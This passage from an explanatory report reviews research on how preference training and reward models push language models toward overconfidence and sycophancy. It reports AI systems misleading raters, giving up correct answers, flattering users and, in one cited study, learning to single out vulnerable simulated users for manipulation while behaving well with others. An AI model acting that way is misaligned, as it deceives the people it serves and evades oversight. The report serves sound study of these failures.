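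A hypothetical case shows why Wen and colleagues needed all these measures. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right both before and after training, and evaluators recognise every correct answer. If they accept 20 of the 50 wrong answers before training and 30 afterwards, approval rises from 70 to 80 per cent with no gain in correctness. The false positive rate rises from 40 to 60 per cent. Wen and colleagues calculated this rate only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong could not affect the comparison.

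They report that RLHF made the model more misleading on both tasks. They judged this by whether approval rose out of proportion to correctness, and whether evaluators made more mistakes and accepted more wrong outputs.

These results concern people's judgements as well as reward model scores. When people approve of incorrect outputs, new labels from the same evaluators would contain the same errors, so the problem is also one of misspecification. With a misgeneralised reward model as the only fault, the policy might have produced outputs that scored well but that people could easily see were bad, such as the two-token summaries described earlier, and approval would have fallen. Misgeneralisation may still have contributed, for example if the reward model learned to favour a feature that also misleads people. Approval and error rates alone are not enough to identify that feature, which may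 not be a confident tone.

### Guessing as a rival explanation

Overconfidence may also have a cause outside preference data. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that scoring models only on accuracy rewards guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0, a model with even a 5 per cent chance of being right averages 0.05 points by guessing, compared with 0 for saying "I don't know".

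A penalty for mistakes changes this. If a wrong answer loses k points, a guess scores p − k(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). The model should therefore answer only if its chance of being right is above 50 per cent when k is 1, and above 75 per cent when k is 3.

Accuracy scoring explains why a model might guess instead of admitting ignorance, but not why it would make the guess sound certain. A grader that checks only the answer gives the same mark to "It's Canberra" and "I think it's Canberra", so accuracy scoring can't explain the preferences that Fein and colleagues and Leng and colleagues found between two versions of the same answer. Even a reluctance to say "I don't know" could come partly from ratings, since refusals lowered quality scores more than any other fault in Hosking and colleagues' study.

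Leng and colleagues' training runs provide the best evidence that the reward model affects the policy too. PPO-M and the version of PPO with prompts requesting confidence used the same prompts and algorithm but different reward models. On TruthfulQA, the Llama model's ECE when answering directly was 39.9 points with the corrected reward model and 54.8 with the ordinary one. Accuracy scoring can't explain this difference, because neither run used it. To isolate the effect of accuracy scoring, researchers could train a policy with automatic answer checking as the only reward and measure whether it became more overconfident.

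Comparisons between published models are weaker evidence. Zhou and colleagues found that the original GPT-3 and a version trained on examples used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while a version trained with RLHF did the reverse. This fits the reward explanation, but the versions may have differed in other ways. RLHF also doesn't always raise expressed confidence, which stayed at its initial level in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment without the length penalty.

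### Rewards for calibration

When a developer can check answers, a suitable scoring rule can reward honest confidence directly. Let y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let s again be the stated confidence. One such rule is

reward = y + 1 − (s − y)²

For a policy with a 60 per cent chance of being right, stating 60 per cent confidence gives an average reward of 1.36, stating 90 per cent gives 1.27 and stating 100 per cent gives 1.20. Stating the true probability always gives the highest average reward. Without the first term, the policy could get the full reward every time by giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence.

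For questions that no program can check, developers still need a reward model that doesn't favour confidence for its own sake. Fein and colleagues tried to remove this preference without retraining the model. They averaged a reward model's internal activations over hedged answers and over direct ones, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction for hedging. They then subtracted each new activation's component along this direction before the model calculated its score.

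This edit reduced the penalty for hedging a correct answer from 22.6 points to about zero without lowering average accuracy on RewardBench 2. The reward models still scored the direct version of a correct answer higher when they could identify it as correct, but generally scored the hedged version higher when they could not.

The results for stated confidence were less consistent. Fein and colleagues attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers and recorded which label each reward model preferred. They measured how well this preference correlated with whether the model could pick out the correct answer. Removing the directions associated with the labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the larger Qwen-based Skywork model. For Skywork's Llama-based model, the same edit lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while a half-strength edit left it almost unchanged.

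The Llama-based model's preference for confidence apparently contained useful information about correctness, which the full edit removed. Developers would therefore have to tune the edit's strength for each reward model, using questions with known answers. Fein and colleagues tested these edits only on reward models, so their results don't show whether a policy trained on the edited rewards would be better calibrated.

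## Agreement with the user in ratings and reward models

A reward model can detect length or a confident tone from the answer alone, but to detect agreement it has to compare the answer with what the user said. Agreement is also harder to define, because researchers use the word "sycophancy" for several different behaviours.

### Kinds of sycophancy

The most familiar kind of sycophancy is agreeing with a false claim. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five AI assistants, including Claude 2 and GPT-4. When users suggested a wrong answer, even while saying they weren't sure, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent. When users credited a famous poem to the wrong poet and asked for an analysis, the assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked.

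An assistant can also abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it. In one example, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020. The user expressed doubt and asked whether it was sure, without offering evidence or another answer. GPT-4 apologised and changed its answer to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions when users challenged it in this way.

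Praise is a different behaviour, because an assistant can flatter the user and still get every fact right. It can praise the user directly or something the user made or likes. Claude 2 called an argument about the colour of the sun strong when a user claimed to like it, but said that the same argument rested on a flawed premise when a user claimed to dislike it.

Finally, an assistant can validate a user's conduct. Suppose a user has secretly read a partner's messages and asks whether this was reasonable. An assistant that only reassures them may say nothing false, but it fails to challenge behaviour that many people would object to.

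Raters need different information to catch each kind of agreement. They can recognise a false claim only if they know the facts. They can see that an assistant has changed its answer, but not necessarily whether the change was right. Anyone can see praise, though some raters may like it. Support for a user's conduct is especially hard to judge, because raters have only the user's account and can't look up how much support is too much.

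### Whether models represent them separately

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested whether some of these behaviours are distinct in language models. They used arithmetic problems and simple factual questions that the model could answer correctly. They varied whether the user's claim was right and whether the response contained praise such as "You are fantastic". This let them compare sycophantic agreement (repeating a false claim), genuine agreement (repeating a true one) and praise.

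For each behaviour, Vennemeyer's team found a direction in the model's activations using the averaging method that Fein and colleagues used for hedging. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. In the early layers of a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25, their similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout.

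The team then added these directions to the activations as the model answered. Averaged over layers, the direction for sycophantic agreement changed its rate by 16.6 percentage points and the rates of the other two behaviours by at most 1.0. In a Llama model, the direction for praise changed the rate of praise by 38.8 points but also had a side effect of 7.9 points. The separation was weaker, but still present, on harder questions about common misconceptions.

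This is strong evidence that praise and agreement are separable, but weaker evidence that genuine and sycophantic agreement have different mechanisms. Suppose a model represents only whether the answer agrees with the user and whether the user is right. The direction for genuine agreement would combine "agrees" with "user is right", and the direction for sycophantic agreement would combine "agrees" with "user is wrong". The two directions would differ even though nothing in the model was specific to sycophancy. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty, and they did not test validation of conduct or emotions.

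Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied what happens when a model gives in to a user who pushes back. Before the pushback, the model had corrected a false claim in half of the conversations and declined to take sides on an opinion in the other half. The team trained simple classifiers on the model's activations to detect when it gave in, and tested whether a classifier trained on the factual conversations also worked on those about opinions.

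The results differed between the two models. With Gemma, a classifier trained on facts had an AUC of 0.98 on other factual conversations and 0.91 on opinions, where 0.5 is chance. With Llama, the AUC was 0.91 on facts but 0.61 on opinions. Steering Llama with separate directions for facts and opinions reduced how often it gave in on opinions to 7 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for one combined direction. Two models are too few to show which pattern is more common, and Baez and colleagues acknowledge that differences between their datasets may have affected the results.

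Both teams studied models that write answers, not reward models, which score them. But reward models usually start out as language models, so a reward model may well penalise agreement with false claims and still reward praise. Developers who want to rule out both problems therefore have to test for each.

### How raters respond to agreement

To find out whether preference data reward agreement, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of a public dataset from Anthropic. For each pair, GPT-4 compared the answers on 23 features, such as which one was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. The team then used these features to predict the rater's choice:

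P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if answer B does and 0 if both have the same amount. Each α is the weight of a feature when the others are held constant. The model predicted 71.3 per cent of unseen choices correctly, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer won, though assertiveness was a better predictor in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. When the user is wrong, agreement and truthfulness therefore favour different answers.

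Even the strongest effects were only about 6 percentage points. An answer with such a feature would beat an otherwise equal answer about 56 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.24 under the Bradley-Terry model. The preference for longer answers in the WebGPT data was about the same size, and the reward model trained on those data depended heavily on length.

Part of the effect may not be sycophancy. The feature covers preferences as well as beliefs, so an answer that gives a vegetarian the meatless recipe they asked for would count as matching the user. The control for truthfulness also depends on GPT-4's judgement. If GPT-4 missed some errors that raters noticed, and users were usually right, the analysis would attribute some of the effect of accuracy to matching the user's beliefs. The team repeated the analysis without some of the data and without individual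 features, but neither check addresses this problem.

### Convincing agreement against a correction

Sharma and colleagues also ran a more direct test with 266 misconceptions, which they sorted into eight levels of difficulty by how likely Claude 2 thought each one was to be true. For each, they imagined a user who stated the misconception and asked for a comment. They prepared three kinds of reply:

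- a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right";
- a paragraph that explained why the user was wrong;
- a persuasive paragraph in support of the misconception.

The preference model used to train Claude 2 (a reward model, in this report's terms) scored the persuasive paragraph higher than the bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored the explained correction higher than the persuasive paragraph, but at the hardest level it scored the persuasive paragraph higher 45 per cent of the time.

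The 95 per cent figure is weak evidence of a preference for agreement, because the bare correction was only a few words long and explained nothing. A reward model that scored detailed answers higher would have produced the same result. The 45 per cent figure comes from a fairer comparison, but each level contained only about 33 misconceptions, so the margin of error is about 17 percentage points. The test was also deliberately difficult. The team prompted a language model to deceive people subtly and used another preference model to select the best of 4,096 attempts. An ordinary assistant's sycophantic answer would probably be less persuasive.

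Five crowdworkers judged each pairing of a persuasive paragraph with an explained correction. They generally preferred the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They could not look anything up, and they had not stated the misconceptions themselves. This suggests that they made mistakes because they found the false arguments convincing, rather than because they enjoyed hearing their own beliefs confirmed.

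### Users who rate their own conversations

Raters might reward sycophancy more when they judge answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues call this arrangement author-coupled labelling and conjecture that it makes both reward models and policies more sycophantic than labelling by independent raters does. They reason that people may favour answers that match their own beliefs, and that someone who has just stated a misconception is sure to hold it, whereas a rater drawn at random might not.

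Suppose that 30 per cent of people hold a certain misconception. They choose the answer that agrees with it 80 per cent of the time, while everybody else does so 20 per cent of the time. If independent raters judge the answers, the agreeing answer wins

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38

or 38 per cent of comparisons. If the users who stated the misconception judge the answers themselves, it wins 80 per cent. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores would put the correction 0.49 points ahead in the first case and the agreeing answer 1.39 points ahead in the second.

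Shapira and colleagues offer this as a conjecture. Researchers could test it by having both users and independent raters judge the same pairs of answers. But independent raters may not solve the whole problem, because they may choose the more supportive answer out of kindness to the user even when they don't share the user's belief, and most of them will share a belief that most people hold.

Approval buttons in chat products are a form of author-coupled labelling, since the person who presses the button usually wrote the prompt. If the conjecture is right, training on these ratings would reward agreement most on questions where users are mistaken. Users also tend to rate advice before acting on it. Someone who asks whether to send an angry message to a colleague may approve of an encouraging answer and regret it the next day, after the rating has been recorded.

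In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in 2026, Cheng, Lee and colleagues concluded that sycophancy makes users more dependent on a chatbot and less willing to act for the benefit of others. If they are right, a developer who treats frequent use as a sign of quality will reward the sycophancy that caused it. Part of the harm will also fall on those other people, who never rate the conversation. Developers therefore need some measure of quality other than the user's approval, such as whether the answer was correct or what an outsider thought of the advice.

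### Reward models given a user's suggestion

Fein and colleagues tested whether a user's suggestion changes which answer a reward model scores highest. They used the same five reward models and four collections of questions as in their work on hedging, and kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user made no suggestion. They then added a right or wrong suggestion to the user's message and measured how often the highest-scoring answer agreed with it.

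| Reward model | Agreement with wrong suggestions | Agreement with right suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa model | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork, smaller Qwen | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork, larger Qwen | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Allen Institute, Llama | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork, Llama | 30.8% | 89.3% |

An ideal reward model would agree with every right suggestion and no wrong ones. The Allen Institute's model agrees with right suggestions most often, but it also agrees with more than half of the wrong ones. The larger Qwen-based Skywork model is best at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, but it still agrees with a wrong suggestion on almost a quarter of the questions it got right when given no suggestion.

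Deference to the user explains only part of this effect. When the user suggested the right answer, the DeBERTa model scored it highest only 60.2 per cent of the time, although it had scored the same answers highest when the prompt contained no suggestion. Simply adding a sentence to the prompt seems to have disrupted its scores. Some of its correct choices may also have been lucky guesses that any change to the prompt could reverse. Replacing the suggestion with an irrelevant sentence would show how much of the effect comes from the suggestion itself.

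Fein and colleagues also tried to remove a direction for agreement from the reward models' activations, as they had for hedging. They could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. This seems to conflict with the clear separation Vennemeyer and colleagues found. One possible reason is that Fein's team edited the final layer. In the Qwen model that Vennemeyer's team studied, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were furthest apart in the middle layers and partly realigned from layer 30 onwards. Reward training may also have brought the two signals together, but neither study tested this.

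### People, reward models and AI judges

In the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues described earlier, reward models chose sycophantic answers to opinion questions, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques, about as often as people did, which was about half the time. But they often chose them on different questions, and they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6 per cent of the pairs. Choosing at random would have led to disagreement on about 50 per cent, so the reward models were only a little better than chance at predicting when people would prefer the sycophantic answer. Some of this disagreement may come from noise in the human judgements.

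The AI judges Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the sycophantic version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer judges may behave differently. If an AI judge chooses the sycophantic version 80 per cent of the time, a reward model that fits its labels will give sycophancy a bonus of about 1.39 points, while labels from people who are evenly split would give it no bonus.

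In the team's example of a sycophantic answer, the assistant praises the user's "insightful question" about exercise and is amazed at how good exercise is for health. The answer combines praise with agreement, and the claim about exercise is true. These results are therefore weak evidence of how the same reward models or judges would treat a false claim, and they don't conflict with the results from Fein and colleagues.

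### Misspecification or misgeneralisation

Shapira and colleagues attribute sycophancy to raters' preferences rather than to a failure of reward modelling, which would make it a case of misspecification. But they assume a reward model with unlimited data and no limits on the scores it can learn. Such a model would reproduce the raters' preferences on every kind of prompt, as far as the Bradley-Terry formula allows. This assumption rules out misgeneralisation, so their theory can't show that real reward models are free of it. They acknowledge that real reward models have limited training data.

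A real reward model can extend a mild preference to cases where raters would reject it. Suppose that 95 per cent of comparisons are about matters of taste, where raters choose the agreeing answer 65 per cent of the time. The other 5 per cent are about false factual claims, where they choose it only 10 per cent of the time. Overall, the agreeing answer wins

0.95 × 0.65 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.6225

or about 62 per cent of comparisons. If the reward model has a single weight for agreement, the best value is ln(0.6225 / 0.3775), or 0.50. It will then prefer agreement on every false claim, although raters preferred the correction 90 per cent of the time.

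Increasing the share of false claims to half would change the weight on agreement to −0.51, and the reward model would then penalise agreement on matters of taste as well. To match the raters on both false claims and matters of taste, it has to detect when a user has made a false claim. This is harder than detecting a long answer, so agreement may be more prone to misgeneralisation than length.

The three Skywork models provide some evidence that this happens. They share a training pipeline but start from different language models, and they agreed with wrong suggestions 23.7, 30.8 and 43.1 per cent of the time. If raters' preferences alone determined how a reward model treats agreement, these rates should be about the same. The comparison is imperfect because each model was tested only on questions it could answer unaided, but the gap between the two Qwen-based models is large, and the smaller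 one did worse. This suggests that a reward model's ability affects how well it limits agreement to correct suggestions.

The explanation also depends on the kind of question. Many of the questions that Fein and colleagues used, including school mathematics problems, have checkable answers. Careful raters would seldom endorse a wrong sum because a user had suggested it, so an agreement rate of 58 per cent is probably well above what they would choose. But on the hardest misconceptions that Sharma and colleagues used, the raters had trouble telling truth from falsehood. A reward model that learned from their judgements would reproduce their mistakes, so misspecification is the better explanation there.

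Sharma's team also found that their preference model selected more truthful answers when they put a request for truth before the conversation. The model evidently had some information about which answers were true that it did not use by default. This result fits both explanations, since the model may have failed to apply that information, or it may have learned correctly that raters value truth more when the user has asked for it.

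A direct test would be to have people judge the same pairs of answers that Fein's team gave to the reward models. If people reject the wrong suggestions that a reward model accepts, the model has misgeneralised. If they accept them too, the fault is in the labels. The judges would need to resemble the original raters and have about as much time for each pair. More careful judges would reject mistakes that the original raters had approved, so a reward model that had accurately learned those mistakes would seem to have misgeneralised.

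## Whether training on these rewards makes models sycophantic

A reward model that favours agreement does not always make a policy more sycophantic. If the policy almost never agrees with false claims, training has few such answers to reinforce. The reward model may also favour agreement on some questions and correction on others. Shapira and colleagues derive an exact condition under which training increases agreement. It depends on both the reward model's scores and the answers the base policy already gives.

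### When optimisation increases agreement

Take a prompt in which the user makes a false claim. Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the claim and 0 for one that corrects it, and let t = 1/β be the optimisation strength. As explained earlier, the best policy multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(t × r) and divides by Z, the average of exp(t × r) over the base policy's answers. Its rate of agreement is therefore the base policy's average of A × exp(t × r), divided by Z. Subtracting the base policy's own rate gives

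change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(t × r)) / Z

where Cov is the covariance over the base policy's answers, meaning the average of the product minus the product of the averages. Z is always positive, so agreement rises exactly when this covariance is positive. The proof works for any bounded property of an answer, so A could equally record whether the answer contains a list or a hedge.

Because A takes only two values, the formula simplifies. Let p be the share of the base policy's answers that agree, m₁ the average of exp(t × r) over those answers, and m₀ the average over the corrections. Then

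change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Suppose that 30 per cent of the base policy's answers agree with a false claim, and that the reward model gives each of these answers a reward of 1 and each correction 0.5. At t = 2, m₁ is e², or about 7.39, and m₀ is e, or about 2.72. Agreement rises by 24 percentage points, to about 54 per cent. If 1 per cent of the base policy's answers agreed instead, the same rewards would raise the rate to only about 2.7 per cent.

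Shapira and colleagues point out that when the base policy is highly confident in its answer, p(1 − p) is close to zero and the effect almost disappears. This protection weakens as optimisation gets stronger, because optimisation multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, which in the example is about 2.7 at t = 2 but about 148 at t = 10. At t = 10, an agreement rate of 1 per cent would rise to 60 per cent.

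Under weak optimisation, exp(t × r) is close to 1 + t × r, and only the average scores matter:

change in agreement ≈ t × p(1 − p) × (average score of agreeing answers − average score of corrections)

The difference in brackets is the mean reward gap. In the 30 per cent example with t = 0.1, the formula gives a rise of 1.05 points, and the exact rise is 1.06.

The mean gap can be misleading when optimisation is stronger. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, which is unusually persuasive, scores 3. Agreeing answers then average 0.3, less than corrections. If the policy initially agrees 30 per cent of the time, agreement falls to 26 per cent at t = 0.5 but rises to 71 per cent at t = 2, because the policy gives the persuasive answers far more often.

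Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule. Agreement (A) changes by N × Cov(A, U^(N−1)), where U is the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than the given answer. If 30 per cent of the base policy's answers agree with the user and all of them outscore every correction, best-of-2 returns an agreeing answer 51 per cent of the time and best-of-4 76 per cent, however small the gap in scores.

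Shapira and colleagues also trace the gap back to the raters. With unlimited data and raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model, the mean gap equals the average log-odds with which raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction. Agreeing answers can therefore win most comparisons and still score lower on average. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60 per cent of the time, and the tenth, a blatant falsehood, does so 1 per cent of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54 per cent of comparisons but score about 0.09 points less than corrections on average, because the falsehood scores so far below a correction that it outweighs the small leads of the other nine.

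### How often reward models favour the agreeing answer

Shapira and colleagues tested how common a positive gap is, using factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set. In some prompts the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user challenged the assistant's first answer by asking whether it was sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user's position and 64 when told to put accuracy first. The team scored all 128 with public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters and compared the average scores of the two sets.

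Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged the assistant than when the user suggested an answer. It was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no better in this respect.

The team then applied best-of-N to a different language model, which wrote its answers without either instruction. As N increased, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on the others. The direction of this result is not surprising, since the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers. But it shows that gaps measured on answers written under instruction can predict how best-of-N changes the answers a model gives without those instructions.

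The reward models favoured correction on most prompts, so optimisation need not increase sycophancy overall. Suppose the gap is 0.5 points in favour of agreement on 35 per cent of prompts and 0.5 points in favour of correction on the rest, with a base rate of 30 per cent throughout. At t = 2, agreement rises to 54 per cent on the first group and falls to 14 per cent on the second. The overall rate falls slightly, from 30 to 28 per cent, so an average over all prompts can hide the fact that the policy has become much worse on the first group.

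Shapira and colleagues found that a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts than the supervised model it started from. This is weaker evidence than the best-of-N result because the team compared two existing public models rather than training one against the reward models whose gaps it had measured.

The instructions may also have changed more than agreement. An answer written to support the user may sound warmer, more assured or less hedged than one written to correct them, and earlier sections showed that reward models respond to such features. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or tone. Some prompts were poor tests of truthfulness. In one printed example, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue, which leaves little to correct. The figure of 30 to 40 per cent is therefore a rough estimate of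 how often these reward models favoured agreement itself.

### Mixed results from Claude

Sharma and colleagues had earlier observed both directions of change with a single preference model, the one Anthropic used to train Claude 2. For each prompt, they drew 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, and used the preference model to pick the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on, up to 32. Picking from more answers reduced how far a user's suggestion swayed the model's answers and how often the model repeated a user's mistake about who had written a poem.

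During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model became more likely to repeat the mistake about the poem. Its feedback on a piece of writing also depended increasingly on whether the user liked the piece.

The two procedures started from different models, which could explain the conflicting results on poems. The difference in how they work could also explain them. Best-of-N chooses among answers to a given prompt, while reinforcement learning changes parameters that the model uses for every prompt. If agreement earned reward on the training prompts, perhaps on matters of taste, the model may have become more likely to agree on questions about poems too. The covariance formula doesn't account for this because it treats each prompt separately.

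Sharma and colleagues also measured how much sycophancy a better preference model could have removed. They sampled 4,096 answers to each misconception from a model instructed to be sycophantic, then compared the answers selected by the Claude 2 preference model with those selected by an ideal judge that always prefers a truthful answer. On the hardest misconceptions, the preference model selected a sycophantic answer about 75 per cent of the time and the ideal judge about 25 per cent. The samples therefore included a truthful answer for about three quarters of these misconceptions, and in about two thirds of those cases the preference model selected a sycophantic answer instead.

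Selection with the Claude 2 preference model still made this deliberately sycophantic model more truthful across the full set of misconceptions. The preference model corrected sycophancy too weakly, rather than pushing a truthful model towards it. Sharma and colleagues similarly note that Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training probably contributed. They argue that a preference model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have trained it out.

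### Sycophancy before preference training

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez and colleagues, 2022) first raised the possibility that sycophancy starts before RLHF. In its test, a user describes their background and views, then asks which of two positions on politics, philosophy or language research the model supports. Larger models matched the user's views more often. According to the summary in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), large pretrained models already did this, and RLHF neither increased nor removed it. But OpenAI's base models showed little or no sycophancy when they were later tested on the language-research questions.

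Yao and colleagues suspected that such studies disagreed because they measured different things. A model changes its answer only if a suggestion shifts its preference by more than that answer's initial lead. If a model prefers the right answer to a wrong one by 1 point of log-odds, and a user's suggestion moves it 2 points towards the wrong one, the model changes its answer. If further training raises the initial lead to 3 points, the suggestion still moves the model 2 points but no longer changes its answer.

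The team measured this influence, which they call the push, in 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The versions came from five families, each with a base model and at least one version from later in training. When a multiple-choice question included someone's claim about the answer, every base model moved towards that claim, and moved further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Later training mostly kept the same order. In 196 of 200 comparisons between two kinds of claim, the kind that had more influence on the base model also had more influence on the finished model.

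Mentioning an option produced much of the effect in base models. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement that the answer was B. Some of the apparent deference in base models may therefore be a response to the mention itself.

The results differed when the user objected after the model had answered. If the user only expressed doubt and asked whether the model was sure, the base models mostly kept their correct answers. Every later version abandoned correct answers more often, even when the team compared questions on which the models started with similar leads. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, was enough to produce this behaviour. In the Tülu 3 family, the fine-tuned version abandoned correct answers most often, and DPO then reduced the rate. In the OLMo 2 family, the rate rose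 at each stage.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, also followed models through their training. They chose three families whose developers had published each stage: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used three tests:

- **Rebuttals:** how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user argues against it.
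- **Opinions:** how often it sides with the user on the questions from Perez and colleagues, where 50 per cent would be neutral.
- **Advice:** how often it validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

| Test | Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
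| Rebuttals | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Rebuttals | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Advice | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Advice | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

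Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. Across all nine cases, the score rose by only about 0.3 points on average. The largest rise after supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 3's 11.7 points on opinions, came from a later stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

The two studies seem to conflict over base models, which gave up correct answers very often in Yang's tests but rarely in Yao's. The methods differ enough to explain this. Yao and colleagues measured the probabilities that models assigned to lettered options after a bare objection. Yang and colleagues had AI judges mark free-form answers after rebuttals that escalated to arguments and citations, and base models often write malformed text in that setting. The studies agree quite well on the effect of preference training. Both found that DPO made Tülu 3 less likely to give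 in, and that the OLMo models became more likely to give in.

### Whether the two explanations conflict

These results are good evidence against the claim that preference training is the main source of sycophancy in every model. They are compatible with the covariance formula, which starts from the supervised model's answers. Supervised fine-tuning can set the rate p, and preference training can then raise or lower it.

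A high starting rate also leaves less room for a further rise. A reward that raises agreement from 30 to 54 per cent would raise it from 90 to only 96 per cent. The reward favours agreement just as strongly in both cases, even though the second rise is much smaller.

Yang and colleagues report that the fine-tuned models had at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy score that the same models had after preference training. This understates the effect of preference training on the opinion test, because a neutral model would score 50 per cent on it. Tülu 3 scored 34.8 points above neutral after fine-tuning and 42.0 points above after DPO. By this measure, fine-tuning accounts for about 83 per cent of the final score above neutral.

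None of the three families used a separate reward model in its preference stage. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 used DPO, and SmolLM3 used a related method. DPO samples no new answers during training, so the results may differ for PPO, which can search for answers that exploit a reward model's bias toward agreement.

Preference training may also have affected the supervised stage indirectly. Yang and colleagues note that stronger language models wrote much of the fine-tuning data, and those models had been through preference training. A small model that imitates their answers could inherit sycophancy that a reward had encouraged in the larger ones. Researchers cannot separate this influence from others using the available training records.

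The team also measured how strongly the training texts activated a direction for sycophancy in each model's activations. They found this direction using paired examples in which the model either matched or contradicted the user's opinion. Preference data and fine-tuning data activated it about equally on average in two of the three model families, but the models were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. Yang and colleagues conclude that exposure to sycophancy was greatest during fine-tuning.

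However, the number of examples is an imperfect measure of their influence. DPO learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected answers, and the chosen ones had higher sycophancy scores in all three families. Even a small difference could matter when it is this consistent. The texts with the highest scores tended to contain cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly reflect tone.

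### Changing the reward in an experiment

Comparing stages of training cannot isolate the effect of the reward, because the data and the algorithm change as well. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) changed the reward but kept the starting model and training method the same. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on an AI judge's scores, using GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt.

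The judge followed rubrics based on values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. For each value, the team wrote one rubric that emphasised it and another that suppressed it. They measured inappropriate agreement, counting only cases where the model failed to challenge a claim that needed correction.

After 1,000 training steps, models trained with the emphasised rubrics showed 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than models trained with the suppressed rubrics. On a seven-level scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, they differed by 0.17 levels. This is good evidence that the reward can cause sycophancy, because the paired runs differed in the rubric.

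The effect was modest, although the team had searched 3,602 values for 20 especially likely to make the judge favour sycophantic answers. When they picked values at random, the effects went in both directions. The experiment used only one small model, and its reward came from written rubrics instead of a reward model trained on comparisons. It therefore shows that a plausible mechanism works, but not how much sycophancy ordinary reward models cause.

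Training directly on users' approval could give models a stronger incentive to be sycophantic. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models with reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users to get good ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with the others.

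A test that averaged over all users would very likely have missed this. The researchers used language models to play the users and designed the situations to include vulnerable users, so the results show that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often training on real users' ratings would do so.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

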